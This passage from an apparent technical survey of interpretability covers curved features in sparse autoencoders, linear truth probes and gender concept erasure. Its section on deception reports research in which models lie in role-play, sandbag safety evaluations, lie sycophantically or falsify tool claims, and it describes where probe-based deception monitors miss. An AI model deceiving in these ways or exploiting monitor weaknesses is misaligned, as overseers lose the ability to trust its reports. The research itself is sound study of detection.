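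The number of latents needed to reconstruct a circle depends on how many can be active at once. Suppose the circle has radius 1, only one latent can be active at a time, and N latents point to evenly spaced places on it. A point halfway between two neighboring latents is at an angle of π/N from each, so its best reconstruction has an error of sin(π/N). Keeping this error below 0.1 requires 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 requires 315. If two latents can be active together, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, pointing up, down, left and right.

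Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature of length t spans d dimensions and at most k latents may represent it at once, with k less than d, then an error of at most ε requires at least

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on the error. For the circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so ten times the accuracy needs about ten times as many latents.

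The theorem assumes that the feature takes every value in some patch of its subspace. The seven days are separate points, so they don't meet this assumption, and seven latents could represent them exactly. A curve winding through six dimensions doesn't meet it either. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve into very similar stretches. So a curved feature doesn't necessarily break into more pieces as the dictionary grows.

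Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the sparsity penalty favours splitting even when the SAE already has enough latents for a perfect reconstruction. As with the combined latent for French recipes, one latent pointing straight at an activation adds less to the penalty than two that have to add up to it. The extra latent in that example merged two features, whereas extra latents here split a single feature. A researcher looking only at the latents can't easily tell merging from splitting. The proof covers SAEs that penalise the sum of latent values, and Dalili and Mahdavi say it does not extend to top-k SAEs.

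Splitting a curve is less of a problem if researchers can regroup the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the three families. Methods based on which latents fire together did better, including one that also counts latents that tend not to fire together, which is how neighbours on a split curve behave. Nine latents make a very small test, but the same method also found a curve nobody had labelled, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

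### Blocks instead of single directions

Another approach builds the groups into the SAE from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with blocks of up to six directions. For each activation, their method keeps the blocks with the largest overall values, without penalizing the individual coordinates inside them. A single block can then represent every day on the circle.

They trained this method, called SASA, and three types of SAE on GPT-2 with the same data and the same number of directions. The table compares SASA with the best of the three SAEs on each measure.

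| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter cases fully absorbed by another latent (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten families, such as weekdays and colours (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

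SASA greatly improves absorption, but its reconstruction is much worse. It loses 1.3% of the model's performance, more than four times as much as the best SAE. The comparison on family members may also favour blocks, because Dalili and Mahdavi chose up to six latents by how well they detected the family as a whole, and a latent that fires on every weekday is little help in identifying which weekday it is.

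One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it. The block separates words about time from other words, but someone who wants to edit only the days still has to find them inside it. In Mistral 7B, removing the block for months lowered the total probability of naming a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a block for another concept left it at 84.7%. This shows that the months block matters for naming months, but the experiment didn't test whether editing the block can change January to March.

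Blocks have also worked well on artificial activations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built activations from known straight and curved features and matched each feature to a block. The blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in a feature, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. They then applied the method to InceptionV1 and found that its well-known curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous curve. The "missing" curve detectors that Gorton's SAEs had found at intermediate angles therefore look like more points on the same curve.

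*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test that used 128 artificial features, half of them curved.

| Method | Average R² for each feature |
|---|---|
| SAE, best single latent | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Best single block | 0.77 |

Blocks kept their score when features tended to occur together, while the grouped latents did worse. But some curved features still split, usually between two blocks at nearly right angles, even with exactly one block per feature. Blocks could also merge features, and one block sometimes held three straight features. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. In two real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram still had to remove quite a few blocks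 at once to see an effect on most features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) builds on the design by adding guidance from the objects in each image, and shows a selected group that responds to baseball gloves.

### Whether features are still directions

Researchers disagree about what curved features mean for the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues consider such features outside its scope. The distance between two points on a curve carries meaning, such as how similar two temperatures are, and they call this "directly at odds" with a theory that is mainly about directions.

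In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied to Engels and colleagues by separating two claims that he and others had treated as one. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning the network adds features together and scales a feature up to make it stronger. He thinks the second claim matters much more, and that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues largely agree. They call their features non-linear only in the sense that they need more than one dimension.

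The evidence so far favors Olah in this argument. The circle of days shows that not every feature is one-dimensional. But the activations that Engels and colleagues rebuilt form something closer to a cone than a ring because the days also vary in strength, as we would expect if features can be scaled. Bhalla and colleagues also model an activation as a sum of points on a few curves, which becomes the usual sum of directions when every curve is a straight line from zero. Their evidence counts more against reading latents one at a time than against adding features together.

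A curve can also be described as a collection of ordinary features, one for each point. Olah suggests using continuity to decide between the two descriptions. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it probably has one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The late phrases moved towards the next day and the early ones towards the previous day. This supports a continuous feature, although the test was only a plot of fourteen phrases at one layer.

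Isolating a single point on a feature makes less sense if the feature is continuous. A reading along Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday as long as every day has strength 1, but a Monday of strength 1.5 reads 0.94 and is wrongly detected as Tuesday. Detecting a single day reliably therefore requires reading both of the circle's coordinates and using the angle.

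Editing one point is harder still. Adding Tuesday's direction to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single latents often works poorly partly because it pushes the activation off the curve in this way. To change the day, a researcher has to remove Monday's position as well as add Tuesday's, as Engels and colleagues did. This necessarily changes the reading for Monday, so a better test of isolation is whether the edit leaves everything outside the circle unchanged.

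Unlike the days of the week, which have seven natural points, the character count has no obvious boundaries, and probes for it are typically off by about five characters. The network is therefore probably not precise enough to have a feature that means "exactly 42 characters". Stretches of the curve may be more meaningful, because dictionaries of different sizes found similar ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line gives it a fixed anchor. But those dictionaries came from the same kind of training, so their agreement could come as much from the method as from the network.

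## Truth: probes that work on one dataset and fail on another

Researchers can check a weekday probe on any input, because everyone agrees which day comes two days after Monday. They can check a truth probe only on simple statements that people can label with confidence, such as "The city of Paris is in France". But truth probes are mainly useful for statements nobody can label, and for models that may be saying something they represent as false. They therefore have to work on inputs quite unlike their training data, but many that score well on one set of statements fail on another.

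### Three ways to find a direction

In all three methods, researchers give the language model one statement at a time and record the activation at the end of the statement. They usually subtract the average activation, so that a reading of 0 falls between true and false.

Logistic regression turns the reading along a direction w into a probability that the statement is true:

p(h) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

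Training adjusts w to make the loss small:

L = −average of (y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)))

Here y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The loss grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong, so the statements closest to the boundary influence w the most.

The difference of means, which also gave the French probe its direction, needs no such adjustment:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation over true statements and μ₋ the average over false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a corrected version, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), for test statements of the same kind as the training statements. Σ records how the activations vary within each group, and the correction turns the direction away from features that vary a lot regardless of truth.

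The third method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They subtract each group's own average, to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no", and train a probe of the logistic form to minimize

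L = average of [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions. Because the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", they score the probe both ways and keep the better result, so accuracy can't fall below 50%.

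### Paris is not in Japan

The first two methods can disagree even on perfect data. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores truth along (1, 0), with a value of 1 for true and −1 for false. The layer also stores whether the names in a statement usually go together, as "Paris" and "France" do. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this association feature could be confused with truth. It has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 1.5 or −1.5. The last three columns give the readings of three probes, each with a direction of length 1.

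| Statement | Truth | Association | Activation | Either method, affirmative statements only | Difference of means, all four | Logistic regression, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1.5 | (1.9, 1.2) | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1.5 | (−1.9, −1.2) | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1.5 | (−0.1, 1.2) | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1.5 | (0.1, −1.2) | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

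In affirmative statements, truth and association always agree. If the training data contain only affirmative statements, both methods return the direction (0.85, 0.53), which mixes the two features, and misclassify every negated statement.

With equal numbers of all four statements, the difference of means is exactly the truth direction, (1, 0). Logistic regression, if trained long enough, converges to (0.8, −0.6). This direction is 37 degrees away from the truth direction but at right angles to association, so association no longer affects the reading. That makes it better for detecting truth but worse for editing it. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to a false statement changes only its truth value. Changing truth by the same amount along the logistic regression direction means adding (1.28, −0.96), which also lowers association by 1.2.

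If only one training statement in ten is negated, the difference of means moves to (0.87, 0.49) and misclassifies the negated statements, because truth and association usually match in the data. Logistic regression would in theory still reach (0.8, −0.6), since that direction depends on the cases closest to the boundary, however rare they are. In practice, researchers stop training early and often penalize large weights, so it would probably end up between the two directions.

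### Negation, transfer and effect

Real probes failed in the same way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small nonlinear network, on the language model LLaMA 30b. After training on six other topics, the probe was right on 82.6% of scientific facts at the model's last layer. It was right on 40.8% of negated versions of such facts at that layer and 37.3% at two earlier layers, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 52.6% and 60.1%.

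They concluded that the probe had learned a property that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and can be easily verified online". Adding negated statements to the training data can rule out the first. The third is harder to rule out because researchers can train only on statements they can label, and nearly all of those are easy to verify.

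Marks and Tegmark replied with simpler datasets and larger models. They trained probes on number comparisons that used both "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, accuracy was above 95% with every method. *How High Is 0.6?* later compared these probes with a decoder that uses only a statement's wording. The decoder got 49% where the published probes got 97%, so shared wording doesn't explain the transfer.

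Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. The 13B model's probe was right 7% of the time and the 70B model's 55%, while the wording decoder was wrong every time. The 13B probe scored far below chance because it separates true and false statements well but reverses the labels, as it would if it had learned that a statement is true when the first number is large.

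Truth can also correlate with how probable a text is. For statements like "Paris is in France", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. The correlation is 0.95 for Spanish-English translation statements, but −0.63 for negated city statements, because the model assigns a high probability to false sentences like "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a control probe on text that states no facts, where the last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. This probe did well on the translation statements but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must have been reading more than probability.

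To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark asked it to label Spanish translations as true or false and shifted the activations along each probe's direction. The effect of the shift on false statements is

E = (D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D₋ and D₊ are the average gaps between the probabilities of answering "TRUE" and "FALSE" on false and on true statements, and D* is the gap on false statements after the shift. E is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. They measured the reverse edit in the same way.

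| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
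| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of truth probe classified these statements about equally well, so their accuracy is little help in determining which direction the 13B model uses. Part of the difference may come from the size of the edit. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that it moved the average false statement's score on the corresponding probe to the average true statement's score. This always makes the edit along a tilted direction shorter than the difference of means.

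The last row of the table weakens the causal evidence, because a direction for probable text also flips many answers even though it is a poor guide to truth. The Spanish translations can't distinguish an effect of truth from an effect of probability, since the two nearly coincide there. Making the same edits on negated statements would be a better test.

### What a method without labels finds

CCS seemed to avoid the labelling problem. Burns and colleagues reported that its accuracy, averaged over five language models and ten datasets, was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. One would hope for this result from a method that reads what a model represents instead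 of what it outputs.

Levinstein and Herrmann could not get Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to work on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, where its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probe was detecting the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss. Subtracting each group's average activation should have removed that difference, but didn't remove it completely.

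Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem arises for any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose g is 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. For a probe with p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g, the first term of the loss is [g − g]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so the total loss is 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can read every such property, or that training would pick these properties.

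Experiments on Chinchilla-70B showed that CCS does sometimes pick features other than truth. The prompts asked whether film reviews were positive, and each ended in "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, told "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and two other methods without labels made the same mistake. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe can't get a low loss by reading that word alone. It has to combine the word with the answer "positive" or "negative", much as a disc's colour in Othello combines whose disc it is with whose turn it is. Whether an answer is correct also depends on a combination, in this case of the answer and the review's sentiment, and the loss doesn't favour either combination.

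In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the effect of wording is removed.

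### A second direction, and where it goes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures under negation with two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τqt_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and q is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The general direction t_G always points towards truth, while t_P reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds their sum, as in the two-neuron example, where τq is the association feature up to scale. The model's fit therefore can't show whether t_P is a second kind of truth or a neighbour such as association.

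In LLaMA3-8B, the general truth direction t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues built a detector, TTPD, that applies logistic regression to the projections of the model's activations onto t_G and a direction for negation. They tested it on new topics and on lies the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer.

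| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did best on statements similar to its training data and lost over 15 points on the lies. The role-play test counted only 104 responses, the clear cases among 208 that one of the researchers sorted by hand. The prompts for honest and dishonest agents also differ, so a detector might respond partly to the prompt's mention of hidden termites rather than to dishonesty.

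Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative city statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On their negations, its AUROC was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, the complete reversal expected from the two-neuron example, and it recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. The two-dimensional subspace therefore seems to be a stage in the computation, which is easy to mistake for the final form when studying only one layer.

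The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each city statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But adding a question slightly improved transfer at layer 25, where a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of 0.96 on city statements without a question and 1.0 with one.

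### From false statements to deception

A list of facts about cities can't test whether a probe detects a model's deliberate falsehoods. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe on activations recorded while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was either instructed to be honest or deceptive or engaged in simple role-play. They tested the probe on more realistic scenarios, including some in which the model deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. It separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

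The false-alarm rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception. Cases where a model discusses a temptation to lie but stays honest would be a harder test, and they are likely more common among the responses a monitor has to judge.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but detect poorly at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. Even 2% is high for an agent, because an honest run of 20 turns would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms on different turns were independent. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation, which can mislead without a false statement, caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

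Gemini was the model that deceived in that test, but the researchers replayed its runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detects how GLM represents another model's suspicious text. This may be useful for auditing, but it can't show that Gemini internally represented its own statement as false.

Evaluation is difficult mainly because researchers need cases where they know that the model represents the truth but says something else. A false answer might be a mistake, and a model that lies on request is also following an instruction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) addressed the first problem by asking each science question twice, the second time with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer from the model's. They counted a case as sycophantic lying if the model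 switched to the expert's answer. The comparison cases used the same biography and question, but the expert preferred another answer and the model kept its original one. This method identifies lies much better than checking answers against a textbook, although a model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer instead of lying about it.

### One truth direction or several

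Ying and colleagues used these cases to ask how many truth directions a model has. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. On sycophantic lying, the AUROC of these probes fell to about 0.55, close to chance, although a probe trained on sycophantic lying detected it nearly perfectly.

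The researchers found the same drop when they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user had asked for false statements, the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. With these reversed labels, the factual probes should score near 0 if they read literal truth and near 1 if they read honesty towards the user. They scored about 0.55, which fits neither.

A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that the narrow probes had failed to find it. But joint training could also succeed without any general feature. If a model stored factual truth along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) would read either one perfectly as long as the other didn't vary. Ying and colleagues raise this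 possibility when discussing their steering experiment. Steering along most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened Llama-8B's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it.

They could predict transfer almost exactly from the geometry. For probe directions a and b, where b comes from the test kind, they compute

similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

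with Σ the covariance of the test activations. This accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. Since b is almost perfect there, a probe that agrees with b has to do well too, so the result tells us more about how to compare directions than about why they differ.

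Chat training may be part of the reason. Factual probes reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

Other recent studies support an intermediate position. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception in Gemma 2 9B. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe for a type was among the three best at detecting it. Chance would give about three such cases, so the types differ. But several types were easy to detect with many of the probes, which suggests a shared signal. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) traced much of the probes' fragility in Gemma 3 to narrow training data. After training on varied writing styles, probes averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data, though a new style is a milder change than a new reason to lie.

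### Telling the explanations apart

A probe trained on dataset A may fail on dataset B for at least three reasons. The probe may have learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in A, the network may have several related features, or the labels on B may match nothing the network represents. One experiment can distinguish these explanations. Researchers first add statements to A until the suspected feature no longer correlates with truth, and retrain the probe. They also train a probe on B itself, with controls such as shuffled labels or a decoder that uses only the wording. Finally, they edit activations along the retrained probe's direction and check which answers change.

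| Explanation | Retrained probe from A, tested on B | Probe trained on B | Edit along the direction from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated neighbour | Works | Works | Changes answers on A and B |
| Several related features | Fails | Works | Changes answers on A only |
| Label matches nothing in the network | Fails | Does no better than its controls | Changes answers on A only |

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), some probes scored near 0 when the model deceived, even though a linear probe could still read the truth from the activations. The failing probes were trained only on contexts where the model complied with a request for correct answers. In those contexts, the true answer and the one the model is about to give are the same, so a probe can't learn to tell them apart. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, even in a model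 that was rewarded for false answers during training and answered falsely on every trial of one type.

Sycophantic lying fits the second explanation better, because a probe trained on it works, while probes trained on factual statements don't transfer to it. But Ying and colleagues did not control for every confound. The factual statements and the answers to a supposed expert differ in format and topic, and either difference could have influenced the probes. They also did not test whether intervening on the factual direction changes sycophantic answers.

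The third explanation is that the model may not have worked out whether the statement is true. This is the easiest explanation to overlook, because the researcher's label is correct. Poulis and colleagues tested equations with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". With one wording of the question, even a probe trained on these equations had an AUROC of only 0.59. If the model didn't work out the sums, its activations contain no truth value for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers, which would be the obvious first step. Correct answers would suggest instead that the model represents truth nonlinearly or at another position in the text.

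A network may also represent something close to truth for which researchers have no label. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text where true statements tend to occur with other true statements. The model first memorized the facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true from false along a line, because this helped it predict what came next. That prediction depends on how reliable the text is, which is different from whether each statement is true. Reliability and truth would differ in a text where a reliable author makes one mistake or a liar says one true thing, so a dataset of such texts could show which one a probe reads.

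## Gender: removing one concept without disturbing others

A probe can classify statements well even if its direction mixes truth with another feature. But deleting that direction from the activations damages both features, so deletion tests isolation more strictly than reading does. Researchers call such deletion concept erasure and often test it on gender, because a program that screens job applicants, for example, should not consider gender. Ideally, the edit would make gender unreadable and leave everything else, such as the person's profession and the grammar of the text, unchanged.

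### One direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender, and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (w · h)w.
3. Repeat both steps on the new activations until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

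One round of INLP is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry some information about gender. On GloVe word representations, 35 rounds lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so INLP had mainly removed the gender information that a linear probe can use.

The researchers then used nearly 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They took activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, and ran 300 rounds. The accuracy of a linear profession classifier fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, but the classifier also became fairer. Across professions, the typical gap between the share of men and the share of women it labelled correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

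Removing a single direction may be enough to hide gender from linear probes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the direction of the difference between the group averages worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every group has the same average activation, no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The converse also holds, and the result applies to any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

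A linear probe can predict gender better than a constant guess if and only if men and women have different average activations. The "only if" half has a short proof. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output on the group's average activation. With a convex loss, the average loss over the group can't be lower than the loss at that average output. So if men and women have the same average activation, guessing that one output for everyone does at least as well as the probe.

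Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, without correlations. It then removes the direction that separates the groups, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the three steps reduce to

r(h) = h − [(c · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (c · Σ⁻¹c)] c

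where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and c is their covariance with the concept's label.

On the biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and narrowed the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

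This is a much smaller loss of accuracy than INLP's 5.7 points, but INLP had a harder task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession because they worried that gender might still be readable within a profession, such as nursing, even if it was unreadable across the whole dataset.

### What removal costs profession

A small example shows that this worry is justified. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and one for profession (1 for a surgeon, −1 for a nurse). Of 100 biographies, 80 fit the stereotype of a male surgeon or a female nurse, so gender and profession have a correlation of 0.6.

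| Biography | Number | Activation | Gender neuron set to 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Female surgeon | 10 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Male nurse | 10 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Female nurse | 40 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

Setting the gender neuron to 0 leaves profession untouched, but a linear probe can still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy. LEACE goes further by subtracting c, here (1, 0.6), from every man's activation and adding it to every woman's, so that both groups average (0, 0).

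Removing gender also weakens the representation of profession. The difference between a male surgeon and a female nurse shrinks from 2 to 0.8, which would be easy to lose in a noisier layer. The R² of the best linear probe for profession falls from 1 to 0.64. In general, it falls to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two features, so a correlation of 0.9 would leave an R² of only 0.19.

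Gender isn't gone either. Among surgeons, women are now at 1.6 and men at 0.4, so anyone who knows the profession can read gender perfectly. Even the rule "above 0 means a man" is right for 80 of the 100 biographies, because it separates surgeons from nurses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses, not accuracy. Training with such a loss would not find the rule, because the 20 exceptions lie four times as far from 0 as the other 80 biographies, and the two groups' effects cancel.

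*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that no choice of eraser avoids this dilemma. The covariance between an activation and gender is the sum of a part within professions and a part between them. If profession correlates with gender and the average activations of surgeons and nurses still differ, the part between professions isn't zero. The total can then be zero only if the part within professions cancels the part between them, so gender is linearly readable within at least one profession. In the example, the two parts are −0.384 and 0.384.

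They measured the effect on image networks, using chest X-rays. The networks had to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the chest tube that doctors often insert to treat it. They also tested a variant of LEACE that equalizes averages only within each diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs.

| What the probe reads | No removal | LEACE | Variant within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
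| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, by a probe that also knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE mainly hurt the linear probe for the diagnosis, while the nonlinear probe lost little. The variant preserved the diagnosis much better. The two methods were about equally effective at hiding the tube from a probe given the diagnosis, though neither hid it well.

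Which edit is better depends on its purpose. An employer who doesn't want software to guess gender needs equal averages overall, and has to accept some damage to profession. A researcher who wants to know whether a network uses gender would do better to set the gender neuron to 0, because LEACE also changes profession. In a real network, nobody knows the gender direction in advance. In this example, though, fitting LEACE to equal numbers of male and female surgeons and nurses would find it, because c would then be (1, 0).

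### When the probe chooses the wrong direction

Another problem with INLP is that it depends on a trained probe. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that such a probe can also rely on profession, even when the neuron for gender is enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose the stereotypical biographies give weaker clues to gender, so that male surgeons are at (0.5, 1) and female nurses at (−0.5, −1), while male nurses are at (2, −1) and female surgeons at (−2, 1). The first neuron alone classifies everyone correctly, but the closest biographies are only 0.5 from the boundary. Many training methods favour a large margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. The direction (0.8, 0.6) puts all four kinds of biography at a distance of 1 from the boundary, so training a probe for the widest margin produces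 this direction.

Removing this direction changes the profession reading from 1 to 0.4 for a male surgeon and from 1 to 1.6 for a female surgeon. The profession classifier's output now depends on gender, which it didn't before.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained not to use the concept being removed. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing a concept the classifier doesn't use should have no effect. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data, enough rounds of removal reduced the classifier to guessing. Two classifiers for tweets ended up below 60% accuracy. A researcher who took these drops as evidence of use would wrongly conclude that all three classifiers relied on the removed concept.

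### Removing grammar

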